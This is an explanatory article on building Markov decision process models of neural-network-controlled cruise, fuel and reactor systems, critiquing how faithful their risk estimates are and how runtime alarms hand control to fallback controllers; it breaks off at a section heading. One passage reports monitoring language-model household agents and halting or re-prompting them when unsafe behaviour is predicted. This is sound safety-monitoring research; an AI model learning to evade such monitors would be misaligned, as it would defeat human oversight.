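# Markov decision process models of AI-controlled physical systems: how they are built for safety analysis and how faithful they are

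## What the model replaces, and what a Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state in steps. Each step consists of a choice followed by a random draw. Planners use MDPs to look for good decisions under uncertainty. Safety analysts also use them in place of systems that are too complicated to analyse exhaustively, such as a car, aircraft or chemical plant controlled by a neural network. The analyst builds a small MDP that behaves roughly like the system, computes the chance of an accident in the MDP, and uses the result as an estimate for the system itself. How far the estimate can be trusted depends on the model's fidelity, which is how closely its predictions, above all its accident probabilities, match the original system.

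### A car that keeps its distance

In an AI-controlled cyber-physical system, software controls a physical process in a feedback loop, and a learned component of the software perceives or makes decisions. The usual small example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car tries to hold a target speed without hitting the car ahead. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in four parts. A sampler reads the speed of the lead car and the gap between the cars. The controller, a neural network, turns these readings into an acceleration command. A data holder joins the separate commands into a continuous signal, and the plant (the physical process, here the car itself) responds. The response changes the gap, the sampler reads the new gap, and the loop repeats until the trip ends.

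Some cars also need a network to make sense of a camera image before the controller can do anything. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write that longer loop as four equations:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)): the physics takes the present state x and the command u to the next state;
- y(t) = g(x(t), v(t)): the sensor produces a reading y, with noise v;
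- z(t) = h(y(t)): the perception network turns the reading into a verdict z, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle";
- u(t) = c(z(t)): the controller turns the verdict into a command.

Substituting each line into the one before gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(h(g(x(t), v(t))))). The output of the network h therefore affects its next input. A mistake at one moment changes the next camera image, and this feedback causes most of the difficulty.

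### Why test drives and network checks leave the question open

Test drives give direct evidence, but it takes a great many miles to show that accidents are rare. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/p miles. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a press account of the report, gives the result for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as 275 million miles without a failure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, and that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence before release.

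The part about fleets is out of date, since Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's robotaxis have now covered 271 million miles with no driver. But those miles came after release, and the calculation assumes one unchanging system, so strictly speaking, retraining the network resets the count to zero. A mileage total is also an average over whatever roads the fleet used, so an engineer can't learn from it which gaps and closing speeds are dangerous.

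An alternative is to analyze the network mathematically. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides such methods into those that check single decisions and those that check whole runs. A check of single decisions determines whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. For example, it can determine whether the network ever selects "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and the sensor noise is bounded. Software for this is mature and needs no model of the surroundings.

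Checking a network by itself can miss failures that depend on the system it controls. *NNV* (2020), a paper on a verification tool of that name, describes a cruise-control network with 5 layers of 20 neurons each that issued a command every tenth of a second. The network was trained on a simplified, linear model of the car and worked well with it. When the developers kept the same network but switched to a nonlinear model of the car, every case they tried to verify came out unsafe. Marzari and colleagues add that a controller can pass a check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound. For example, a car that closes the gap to the car ahead by half a metre each second might satisfy any reasonable rule about individual accelerations until the two collide.

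Checking a network's single decisions can be enough, however, if someone has already proved by other means that whole runs are safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start with a rulebook of permissible accelerations for each gap and relative speed. They prove, with the physics included, that any controller obeying the rulebook never collides, however long the trip. After that, they only need to check the network's single decisions against the rulebook. But this check only gives a yes or a no. If an actuator fails one time in a thousand, a crash may well be possible, and the useful question is how often crashes happen.

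Checking whole runs directly means tracking every state the car could reach at each step, through both the physics and the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still describes scalability as the central obstacle. One family of tools pushes sets of possible states forward through time, and the sets grow until they are too large to prove anything. Another encodes the whole loop as a single optimisation problem, which becomes too large to solve for big networks. Most of these guarantees also cover only a fixed time, often seconds, but Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. A small probabilistic model avoids some of these problems by leaving out detail, which makes it possible to analyse long runs and calculate probabilities.

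### States, cells and choices

The *concrete state* is the full condition of the real or simulated system at one moment. For the cruise control in *OVERT* (2021), another verification paper, it consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each of the two cars. The exact temperature of a bath is also a concrete state. Because these quantities vary continuously, there are infinitely many concrete states, and no table can list them all.

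An *abstract state*, or *cell*, is a group of concrete states that the model treats as a single state. For the car, a cell might contain every situation in which the gap is between 20 and 30 metres and the follower is closing at up to 5 metres per second. The model then predicts the same future for a car at 20.1 metres as for one at 29.9 metres if both are in this cell.

A *Markov chain* is a model in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because the odds for a player's next square depend on the current square and the die, not on how the player got there.

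An MDP adds choices. It has a finite set of states S, a starting state, a set of actions A, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s. For each action permitted in a state, the probabilities add up to one. Labels mark the states that count as unsafe. Snakes and ladders would become an MDP if the player chose between two different dice before every throw. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square the robot can go east or southeast. If it tries to go east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

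A *scheduler*, also called a "policy" or "strategy", is a rule that determines every choice, such as "take the small die whenever a snake lies within six squares". Once a scheduler is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with only one action available in each state.

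The choices in the model sometimes represent the car's decisions. In the model of Xie and colleagues, for example, an action is the controller's rounded output. But the network has already fixed what the car does in each situation, so the analyst can instead use the choices to represent ignorance of where in a cell the system is. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) let each choice in a cell stand for a different part of that cell. Choosing then means supposing that the system is in that part, and nobody in the real world makes the choice. They number the choices instead of naming them after actions, mainly to avoid confusion with the car's decisions.

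An *interval MDP* gives only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. For example, a worn die might show a six between 10% and 25% of the time. Intervals suit probabilities estimated from data, because a finite number of observations can't determine a probability exactly.

A *conservative abstraction* is a model that includes every behaviour of the original system, so its worst-case risk is never below the true risk. For example, "20 to 40 minutes" is a conservative abstraction of a bus route's journey times if every journey falls within that range. A passenger who allows 40 minutes will always arrive on time, and often early.

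### Asking for a probability

A typical safety query is for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, where k is called the *horizon*. *Probabilistic model checking* computes such probabilities exactly on a finite model, and PRISM and Storm are the best-known programs for it.

The computation runs backwards from the end. Write V_k(s) for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. With no steps left the answer is trivial: V_0(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With k steps left, an unsafe state still has the value 1, and for any other state of a Markov chain

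V_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the risk with k steps to go is the average of the risks with k − 1 steps to go, weighted by the chance of landing in each state. The grid robot shows the arithmetic, with a goal in place of a hazard. Suppose it keeps trying to go east. The chance of success within one step is 0.6. Within two it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, because a robot that stays put has one attempt left, and that attempt is worth the 0.6 from the line before.

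On an MDP the same question has no single answer. The model assigns probabilities to the outcomes of a choice but none to the choice itself, so every scheduler produces its own number. What the analyst can compute is the smallest and the largest of them. To get the largest, the formula takes the maximum over actions at each step:

V_k(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

and a minimum in the same place gives the smallest. For safety the maximum is the one that counts. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification accordingly: an MDP satisfies a requirement such as "the risk is at most 1%" only if it does so under every scheduler. Cleaveland and colleagues work with the mirror image, the minimum probability of staying safe, which is one minus the maximum risk.

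*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) explains that, with a finite horizon, the scheduler that attains the maximum or minimum may have to choose differently in the same state depending on how many steps remain. Similarly, an ice-hockey team that is a goal behind withdraws its goalkeeper only in the last minutes. The backward computation handles this without extra work because it computes a new maximum or minimum for each number of remaining steps.

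Interval MDPs need one more operation because each transition probability is given only as a range. To calculate worst-case risk, a simple procedure described by Suilen and colleagues assigns every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest states first, up to their upper bounds. For example, suppose a car in the cell "near" moves to "crash" with probability 0.01 to 0.05, stays "near" with 0.2 to 0.5, and moves to "far" with 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose also that the risks over the remaining steps from these three states are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The lower bounds add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to assign. Adding 0.04 to "crash" brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.25 goes to "near", so "far" stays at its lower bound. The worst-case risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.10. Assigning the remaining probability to the safest states first gives the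 best-case risk, 0.046.

All of this arithmetic is exact for the model, but the results can still be wrong for the car. A very small example shows how this can happen.

### Two positions in one cell

Suppose a system has two safe positions, a1 and a2, and an unsafe state U. It moves deterministically from a1 to a2 and from a2 to U. Starting from a1, the probability of reaching U is 0 within one step and 1 within two.

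We can merge a1 and a2 into one cell A and build the model by counting transitions, as Xie and colleagues do on a much larger scale. Each simulated run from a1 contributes two transitions out of A. The step from a1 to a2 counts as "A to A", and the step from a2 to U counts as "A to U". Half of the transitions lead to U, so in the model A has a 0.5 probability of moving to U at every step. The backward computation gives V_1(A) = 0.5 and V_2(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For a run starting at a1, the first value is too high by 0.5 and the second is too low by 0.25.

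More data would not change the estimate of one-half, because the error comes from grouping a1 and a2 into one cell, which breaks the assumption that only the present state matters. In the real system, a run that started at a1 and has already spent one step in A is certainly at a2 and will move to U next. The model doesn't record that step, so it again gives the run a one-half chance of moving to U. The estimate also depends on where the simulated runs begin. If half of them start at a2, two thirds of the recorded transitions from A lead to U, and the same system produces a different model.

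Intervals don't help either if they reflect only the limited number of observations. Suppose the analyst replaces the one-half with a range from 0.45 to 0.55. The risk within two steps then lies between about 0.70 and 0.80, which excludes the true value of 1. Cleaveland and colleagues separate two sources of error for this kind of reason. One is the uncertainty of estimating a probability from data, which is all this interval covers, and the other is the mismatch between a cell and the varied states inside it.

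A conservative model handles the mismatch by giving A two choices, one for each position it might stand for: under the first the system stays in A, and under the second it goes to U. The maximum risk within one step is 1, from the scheduler that goes to U at once, and the minimum is 0, from the scheduler that stays. Both values are the same within two steps, because a scheduler may pick "stay" twice. The real system cannot do that, but the model allows it because it doesn't record which position the system has already left. At both horizons, the model shows only that the risk is between 0 and 1, which is correct but useless.

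Bacci and Parker prove a general correctness result for their construction, which is that the true risk from any concrete state is at most the maximum risk the MDP assigns to the cell containing it. The theorem does not limit how much that maximum can exceed the true risk.

Splitting A so that a1 and a2 are separate cells fixes the problem in the example. Each cell then has only one possible successor, and the computation gives V_1(a1) = V_0(a2) = 0 and V_2(a1) = V_1(a2) = V_0(U) = 1.

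| Model | Safe cells | Risk from a1 within one step | Risk from a1 within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted transitions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Choice left open | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Cell split in two | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Real system | – | 0 | 1 |

An analyst wants a small model that gives tight answers with a guarantee. Here, adding one cell was enough to make the answers both tight and guaranteed, but it usually takes more. Dividing the range of each of the six numbers in the cruise-control state into ten intervals produces a million cells, and using twenty intervals produces 64 million. Even then, every cell contains infinitely many states, so splitting cells narrows the range of answers but seldom reduces it to a single value. Xie and colleagues keep the model small by merging and counting but have no guarantee, while Bacci and Parker keep the guarantee but have to accept looser bounds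 or use more cells.

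## Cruise control, fuel control and a chemical reactor: building the model from simulated runs

Xie and colleagues call their merge-and-count method Mosaic, a name Bacci and Parker had already given to their conservative method, which works quite differently. Xie's method needs little more than a simulator. The analyst runs it many times, records what happens and builds the MDP from the records, without writing down the equations of the car or looking inside the network. This makes the method easy to apply to systems that are too complicated for a proof, but everything in the finished model depends on which runs the analyst recorded and how the cells group them.

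### Three systems and nine controllers

Xie and colleagues used three standard simulated benchmarks. Two of them, an adaptive cruise control and a chemical reactor, come from MathWorks, a maker of engineering software. The reactor's controller has to keep the concentration of a reagent in the outflow near a target while the reactor moves from a low to a high conversion rate. The third is a Toyota model of an engine's fuel supply. The pedal angle and engine speed are external inputs, and the controller decides how much fuel to inject to keep the air-to-fuel ratio near its ideal value, about 14.7.

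| System | Safety requirement behind the model's labels | Neural controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | For 50 seconds, the gap is at least the safe distance plus 1.4 times the car's own speed | DDPG, SAC, TD3, two supervised networks |
| Fuel control | For 30 seconds, the air-to-fuel ratio stays within 10% of its reference value | Two supervised networks |
| Chemical reactor | From second 27 to second 30, the concentration error is at most 0.35 | DDPG, TD3 |

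DDPG, SAC and TD3 are reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a network by trial and error to earn a high reward. The supervised networks learned from recordings of a conventional controller. They are small, and the largest has three layers of 50 neurons. Each of the nine controllers needs its own model, because two controllers can put the same car in quite different situations.

### Recording the runs

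For each controller, Xie and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs with randomly sampled inputs, such as the speed of the lead car. They recorded the state of the system, the controller's output and a *robustness value*, the margin by which the system satisfies a requirement (if positive) or violates it (if negative).

Robustness values come from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. One of the paper's examples is a speed limit of 60 km/h that holds for 30 seconds. A run with a top speed of 45 km/h has a robustness value of 15, and a run that reaches 62 km/h has a value of −2. The model also needs a value for each state. For the cruise control, the natural choice is the actual gap minus the required one. If the safe distance is 20 metres and the car travels at 25 metres per second, the required gap is 20 + 1.4 × 25 = 55 metres, so an actual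 gap of 60 metres gives a value of 5.

Xie and colleagues describe the system behind these records as a *Moore machine*, whose next state depends on its present state and an input, and whose output depends only on its present state. A simple example is a turnstile that a coin unlocks and a push locks again, with a light that is green whenever the turnstile is unlocked. In Mosaic, the state is the condition of the physical system, the input is the controller's command and the output is the robustness value. A car's states are continuous, so its machine can't be written out in full, and the 20,000 runs serve as a sample of its transitions.

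A Moore machine is deterministic, so the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The probabilities in the finished MDP therefore come from the random inputs and from merging different states into one cell. A transition probability of 0.01 means that 1% of the relevant recorded steps took that transition. An analyst who sampled lead cars that brake harder would get different probabilities for the same car and network.

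### Cells, actions and counts

To make the cells, Xie and colleagues first reduce the number of quantities in each state with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction gives one new coordinate, a weighted sum of the original quantities. Mosaic keeps only the first three coordinates.

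It then divides the range of each of the three coordinates into ten intervals of equal length, which gives 1,000 boxes. Ten intervals on each of six quantities would give a million. All recorded states in the same box form one cell. Because the intervals are equal in length, a single extreme run can widen all ten of a coordinate's intervals if the range spans the lowest to the highest recorded value.

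The actions of the MDP are the controller's outputs rounded to integers, so accelerations of 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second squared both become action 1. Rounding is quick, but it is crude when the outputs are small, since commands of −0.4 and 0.4 both become 0 although one slows the car and the other speeds it up.

The transition probabilities are relative counts:

P(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

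Here N(s, a, s′) is the number of recorded steps that went from cell s to cell s′ when the rounded output was a, and N(s, a) is the number of recorded steps that started in s with that output. For example, if 200 recorded steps started in a cell with rounded output 0, and 150 stayed there, 48 went to a neighbouring cell and 2 went to an unsafe one, the model's probabilities for these transitions are 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01.

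The formula treats each action separately, so the model doesn't record how often the controller took each one. A network might brake hard in only 1% of its visits to a cell, but the MDP includes hard braking among the actions available there, and a scheduler may choose it every time.

In the last step, Mosaic labels a cell unsafe if the lowest robustness value among its states falls below a threshold, and safe otherwise. This rule is cautious, because a single state below the threshold is enough for the whole cell to be labeled unsafe.

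### Splitting mixed cells

The labelling rule exaggerates the danger wherever the border between safe and unsafe states runs through a cell, so Xie and colleagues refine the model. They compute the variance of the robustness values in each cell. If it exceeds a threshold, they train a *support vector machine* to separate the states with negative robustness values from those with values of zero or more. This classifier looks for the border that separates two groups of points by the widest margin. The new border becomes part of the definition of the cells, and the analyst rebuilds the MDP with it.

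The experiments used a variance threshold of zero, so a cell qualified for splitting as soon as two of its states had different robustness values. However, the classifier can only separate safe states from unsafe ones. If every car in a cell satisfies the distance requirement, some by 1 metre and some by 40, the variance is large but there are no unsafe states to separate, so the cell presumably stays whole.

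The reported state counts range from 323, for the reactor under TD3, to 1,507, for the cruise control under SAC. The grid has 1,000 boxes, so refinement must have added at least 507 cells to the SAC model. Most of the other models have fewer than 1,000 cells, so the runs never entered many of the boxes. The number of transitions varies much more, from 1,208 for one of the fuel controllers to 94,574 for one of the supervised cruise controllers.

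Most of this recipe comes from work on recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had already combined PCA, equal intervals and relative counts to turn such a network into a Markov chain. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) built an MDP and refined it until its estimates of how well the network tolerates small input changes agreed with the results of actually changing the input. Mosaic's refinement goes through the cells once, uses only robustness values, and includes no comparable check against the original system.

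### How often the labels match

Xie and colleagues tested each finished model by sampling 1,000 runs. For every concrete state in these runs, they compared the label based on the state's own robustness value with the label of its cell. They call the share of matches the model's "preciseness". The results for the five cruise controllers were as follows:

| Cruise controller | Transitions in the model | States whose label matches their cell's |
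|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,983 | 88.51% |
| SAC | 23,396 | 91.31% |
| TD3 | 12,857 | 83.27% |
| Supervised, 3 layers of 50 neurons | 94,574 | 84.15% |
| Supervised, 4 layers of 30 neurons | 2,729 | 82.96% |

The average is 86.04% for cruise control, 99.99% for fuel control and 99.91% for the reactor. The overall figure of 92.22% is an average over the nine controllers, five of which are cruise controllers. Weighting the three systems equally would give 95.31%.

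Xie and colleagues suggest that cruise control did worse because its state has more dimensions, so the number of coordinates and intervals would need more tuning. They may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it because they used the same three coordinates and ten intervals for every model. Another possible reason is that the cars spend more time close to the limit. A system that stays far from its limit would get nearly perfect agreement even with very coarse cells, because hardly any cell would contain both safe and unsafe states. The size of the model doesn't seem to matter much, since the two supervised cruise controllers have almost the same score although one model has about 35 times as many transitions as the other.

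The percentage also combines two errors with very different consequences. A needless alarm occurs when a safe state falls in a cell labelled unsafe, and a missed danger occurs when an unsafe state falls in a cell labelled safe. The 20,000 runs used to build the model can produce only needless alarms, because one unsafe state makes its whole cell unsafe. New runs can also produce missed dangers, when an unsafe state falls in a cell where all the earlier states were safe. Xie and colleagues do not report the two errors separately or say whether the 1,000 test runs were new.

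### The missing base rate

A score of 88% is hard to judge without knowing how many of the states were safe. If 99% of them were, a useless model that labels every cell safe would score 99%. Xie and colleagues don't report this share for their 1,000 runs, but other experiments in the paper give some idea of it.

For the DDPG cruise controller, the useless model that labels every state safe would probably have scored higher than Mosaic. In 30 separate searches with random inputs, Xie and colleagues never found a run that violated the distance requirement used for the labels. In another test, with a similar distance rule, the same car kept a safe distance in 98.8% of all time steps. If the 1,000 sampled runs were similar, nearly all their states were safe, and labelling everything safe would have beaten Mosaic's 88.51% by about ten points. Most of Mosaic's mismatches for this controller would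 then be false alarms, as one would expect when a single unsafe state is enough to label a whole cell unsafe.

This doesn't make the model worthless. When accidents are rare, a model that labels every state safe is right almost all the time, but one that catches unsafe states and sometimes raises false alarms is preferable. Overall agreement is therefore the wrong measure. It would be more useful to know what share of the unsafe states the model labels unsafe, and what share of its unsafe labels are correct.

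For the two supervised cruise controllers, the evidence conflicts on how common unsafe states are. Random searches found a violation in only 5 and 2 of 30 attempts, which suggests that unsafe states are rare. Yet in the test with the similar distance rule, these cars kept a safe distance in only 51% and 53% of time steps. Scores of 84% and 83% are a real achievement if about half the states were unsafe, but not if violations were as rare as the searches suggest.

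### Correct labels with wrong probabilities

The comparison covers only the labels, but a safety query also depends on the transition probabilities, which Xie and colleagues did not compare with the behaviour of the original system. Even perfect agreement on the labels would therefore not show that the model predicts accidents correctly.

In the earlier example of two safe positions in one cell, the labels would agree perfectly even though the model's risk estimate is wrong. Refinement would not help, since the cell has no unsafe state to split off. Similarly, two cars may both satisfy the distance requirement now while one is closing in fast and the other is falling back.

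Refinement also makes the score less informative, because the support vector machine separates safe states from unsafe ones and the test then measures how well the cells make that same separation. A high score is therefore evidence that the refinement worked, but weak evidence about anything the refinement was not designed to improve. A more independent test would start many simulated runs in the same cell, count how many reach an unsafe state within, say, ten steps, and compare that frequency with the model's prediction.

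Xie and colleagues set up a supplementary website for results that did not fit into the paper, but it doesn't settle the matter because it repeats the same averages and the same explanation for the lower cruise-control score. The group also released its code and benchmarks, which other researchers could use to run the missing comparison without building anything new.

### Transitions that never occurred

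A transition that does not appear in the 20,000 runs gets a probability of zero. This does little harm for common events, but accidents are rare in most of these systems, and random sampling finds rare events slowly.

If none of the 200 recorded steps from a cell under some action led to an unsafe cell, the model assigns that transition a probability of zero. By the same calculation as for test drives without a crash, the data only show with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. At 1.5% per step, a system that spent ten steps in the cell under that action would have about a 14% chance of entering an unsafe cell, while the model would put that chance at zero.

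Small counts give imprecise probability estimates even when they are not zero. In the earlier example, 2 of 200 steps led to an unsafe cell, so the model recorded a probability of 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.036. Mosaic keeps only the ratio, so it records 1 step out of 2 and 10,000 out of 20,000 as the same probability. Keeping the counts and using them to build an interval MDP would preserve this uncertainty.

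### Choosing coordinates by variance

PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which are not necessarily the ones that matter for safety. For example, the gap in the recorded runs might range from 20 to 120 metres while the difference in speed between the cars rarely exceeds 3 metres per second. PCA on the raw numbers would weight the gap heavily and might drop the speed difference. A car 30 metres behind the leader and closing at 3 metres per second could then share a cell with one 30 metres behind and dropping back at the same rate.

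The result also depends on the units. Measuring the gap in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which makes PCA favour it even more, although nothing about the car has changed. Analysts can avoid this problem by rescaling every quantity first, but they would still be choosing coordinates by how much the states differ and not by what happens next. In the *DeepStellar* paper, Du and colleagues acknowledge that PCA ignores differences along the directions it drops.

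Linear discriminant analysis, an alternative to PCA, looks for directions that separate labelled groups. *DeepCover* (2024) uses it in place of PCA in the DeepStellar method, with the recurrent network's predicted classes as the groups. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023), which learns MDPs from recorded runs as Mosaic does, groups states by the action taken in them. A safety analyst could instead group states into several bands of robustness values. Labelling them only "safe" or "unsafe" would not be enough, because the technique yields only one direction for two groups.

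The project page *semantics abstraction* describes a method that forms the cells directly from robustness values instead of physical coordinates, again with a cruise control as the example. A state that satisfies the distance requirement by 15 and violates a speed requirement by 7 becomes the pair (15, −7). The method rescales each number to lie between −1 and 1, then divides each scale into segments. Each combination of segments is a cell. Using fewer segments makes the model smaller but less accurate, because the value assigned to a cell then differs more from the values of the states in it.

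To measure how much this inaccuracy matters, the developers built nine models with increasingly large errors for each of two systems, and used them to guide controllers that choose actions by predicting robustness values. As the errors grew, the controllers satisfied their requirements less often. In one system, which has separate requirements for a ball and a plate, satisfaction of the plate requirement fell to about 75% when the error in its values reached roughly 0.0034. The controllers still did relatively well on the ball requirement with errors of a similar size. So probably no single level of accuracy is good enough for every requirement, and an average such as Mosaic's 92.22% can hide a requirement for which the model is too coarse.

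Cells built from robustness values should match the safety labels very well, since the labels are made from the same numbers, but they don't solve the problem with the transition probabilities. Two cars that each have 15 metres to spare get the same robustness value for distance, even if one is about to use up the margin and the other is not. Predicting the next step also requires the rate at which the gap is changing, which the robustness value at a single moment doesn't contain.

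## The same three systems: using the model to raise alarms and find failures

Xie and colleagues used their models in two ways. During a run, the model raises an alarm that triggers a switch to a conventional controller. Before release, it helps engineers search for inputs that make the system fail. Both experiments also give some indirect evidence about the transition probabilities, which nobody had compared with the original systems.

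### When the alarm goes off

Every five seconds, the monitor looks up the cell that contains the system's current state and uses PRISM to check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps is greater than 80%. If it is, a fallback controller takes over from the network. The cruise control and the reactor fall back on model predictive control, which uses equations of the physical process to plan ahead. The fuel system falls back on a simpler controller that corrects the fuel rate based on the current and accumulated error.

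On an MDP, though, this probability depends on the scheduler. According to *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, a bound such as "greater than 0.8" must hold under every scheduler. So the alarm goes off only when the minimum probability exceeds 80%, meaning that even the safest choice of recorded actions would very likely lead to an unsafe cell.

This rule can miss dangers. Suppose that in some cell, coasting leads to an unsafe cell with probability 0.95 and hard braking does so with probability 0.10. If the network coasts on 99% of its visits, the true risk is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.94. But the MDP doesn't record how rarely the network brakes hard, so the minimum is only 0.10 and the rule raises no alarm.

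An alarm based on the maximum would catch this case, but it would also go off in a cell where the network brakes on 99% of its visits and the true risk is 0.11. Keeping the action frequencies would avoid both errors, because the model would then be a Markov chain with one probability per cell. The minimum is an especially poor choice for a system with a fallback controller, because by the time every recorded action is dangerous, the fallback may not be able to do much either.

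The alarm can also go off simply because the car is already in an unsafe cell. The query counts the present state, so such a car meets the condition under every scheduler. For cruise control, the labels require a gap of the safe distance plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, but the monitoring test counts a time step as safe whenever the gap is at least the safe distance. At 25 metres per second, the alarm can therefore go off when the gap is still up to 35 metres longer than the test requires. A simple rule that compared the gap with the stricter requirement would also raise these alarms, without any MDP, but Xie and colleagues did not test one.

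The timing may also cause missed alarms. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the cruise control from *NNV*, ten steps cover only one second, and the next query comes four seconds after that.

### Results with the alarm switched on

For each network, Xie and colleagues simulated 100 runs with random inputs and computed the average share of time steps that met a safety criterion and a performance criterion. For cruise control, the performance criterion is a speed within 0.2 of the target. For the other two systems, it is an error within a tighter limit than safety requires.

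| Network | Safety alone | Safety with alarm | Performance alone | Performance with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, DDPG | 0.9880 | 0.9880 | 0.2934 | 0.3134 |
| Cruise, SAC | 0.9299 | 0.9559 | 0.9390 | 0.9435 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 0.8537 | 0.9242 | 0.9418 | 0.9606 |
| Cruise, supervised, 3 layers | 0.5109 | 0.9753 | 0.9101 | 0.6363 |
| Cruise, supervised, 4 layers | 0.5311 | 0.9733 | 0.8157 | 0.6924 |
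| Fuel, supervised, 3 layers | 0.8449 | 0.7589 | 0.7700 | 0.6658 |
| Fuel, supervised, 4 layers | 0.7863 | 0.7001 | 0.6896 | 0.6038 |
| Reactor, DDPG | 0.8361 | 1 | 0.6988 | 1 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9643 | 1 |

The largest gain in safety, from 0.5109 to 0.9753, is weak evidence about the model. Driving alone, the cruise control's fallback scores 0.9744 for safety and 0.6475 for performance, almost the same as the monitored system. Most likely the alarm went off so often that the fallback did nearly all the driving. A network that spends half its time closer than the safe distance is in unsafe cells at least that often, so the alarm can go off without any forecast.

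The TD3 cruise controller is better evidence for the method. Its safety rose from 0.8537 to 0.9242 and its performance from 0.9418 to 0.9606, even though the fallback's own performance is much lower, so the alarm seems to have triggered switches when they helped. The reactor under DDPG improved even more, with both scores rising to 1, but without the fallback's own scores it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the timing of the switches.

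For fuel control, the alarm made things worse. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the fallback, which scored 0.7177 and 0.6143, worse than either network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the four-layer network with the alarm scored lower on both measures than the fallback alone. Switching back and forth may itself disturb the engine, or the difference may be chance. The alarm was also set to detect a different kind of failure from the one the score counted, because the model's labels count a deviation of up to 10% in the air-to-fuel ratio as safe, while the test allowed only 2%.

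A query took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds to simulate a whole run, and Xie and colleagues call this overhead negligible. It looks small partly because the simulator is slow. On the road, the delay itself matters, and a car at 25 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time. Engineers could avoid the delay by running the backward computation beforehand, since it gives the answer for every cell at once, and storing the results in a table. The largest of the nine models would need only 1,507 entries.

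### More cautious alarms

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) deal with ignorance the opposite way in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. Their monitor has to infer the state from noisy observations alone, such as a landing aircraft's camera view of vehicles on the runway. They learn an interval for each transition probability and base the alarm on the highest risk that any model within those intervals allows.

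They compared this monitor with one that uses plain relative counts, as Mosaic does. Their test systems were finite Markov models, so they could compute the correct risk for each sequence of observations. In a benchmark with two robots that may collide, the counting monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small, but in a benchmark built to contain rarely visited regions, the counting monitor rated some highly dangerous situations as low-risk.

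The more cautious interval monitor raises more false alarms, though the increase was modest on most of the smaller benchmarks. The intervals helped less when Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables from the learner. On a snakes-and-ladders benchmark simplified in this way, even the interval monitor underestimated a noticeable share of the risks. This is the same limit as in the example of two positions in one cell.

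*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) avoids the scheduler problem by learning a Markov chain, which gives a single probability for each state. It also adds a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition, so that those missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. In simulated driving, the longest warning before a collision or traffic violation was 15.84 seconds at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds.

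The response to an alarm affects both safety and task completion. Wang and colleagues also monitored household agents controlled by language models. Prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent finished fewer tasks. The supervised cruise controllers had a similar trade-off, which a more accurate model would reduce only by preventing unnecessary interventions.

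### Searching for an input that causes a failure

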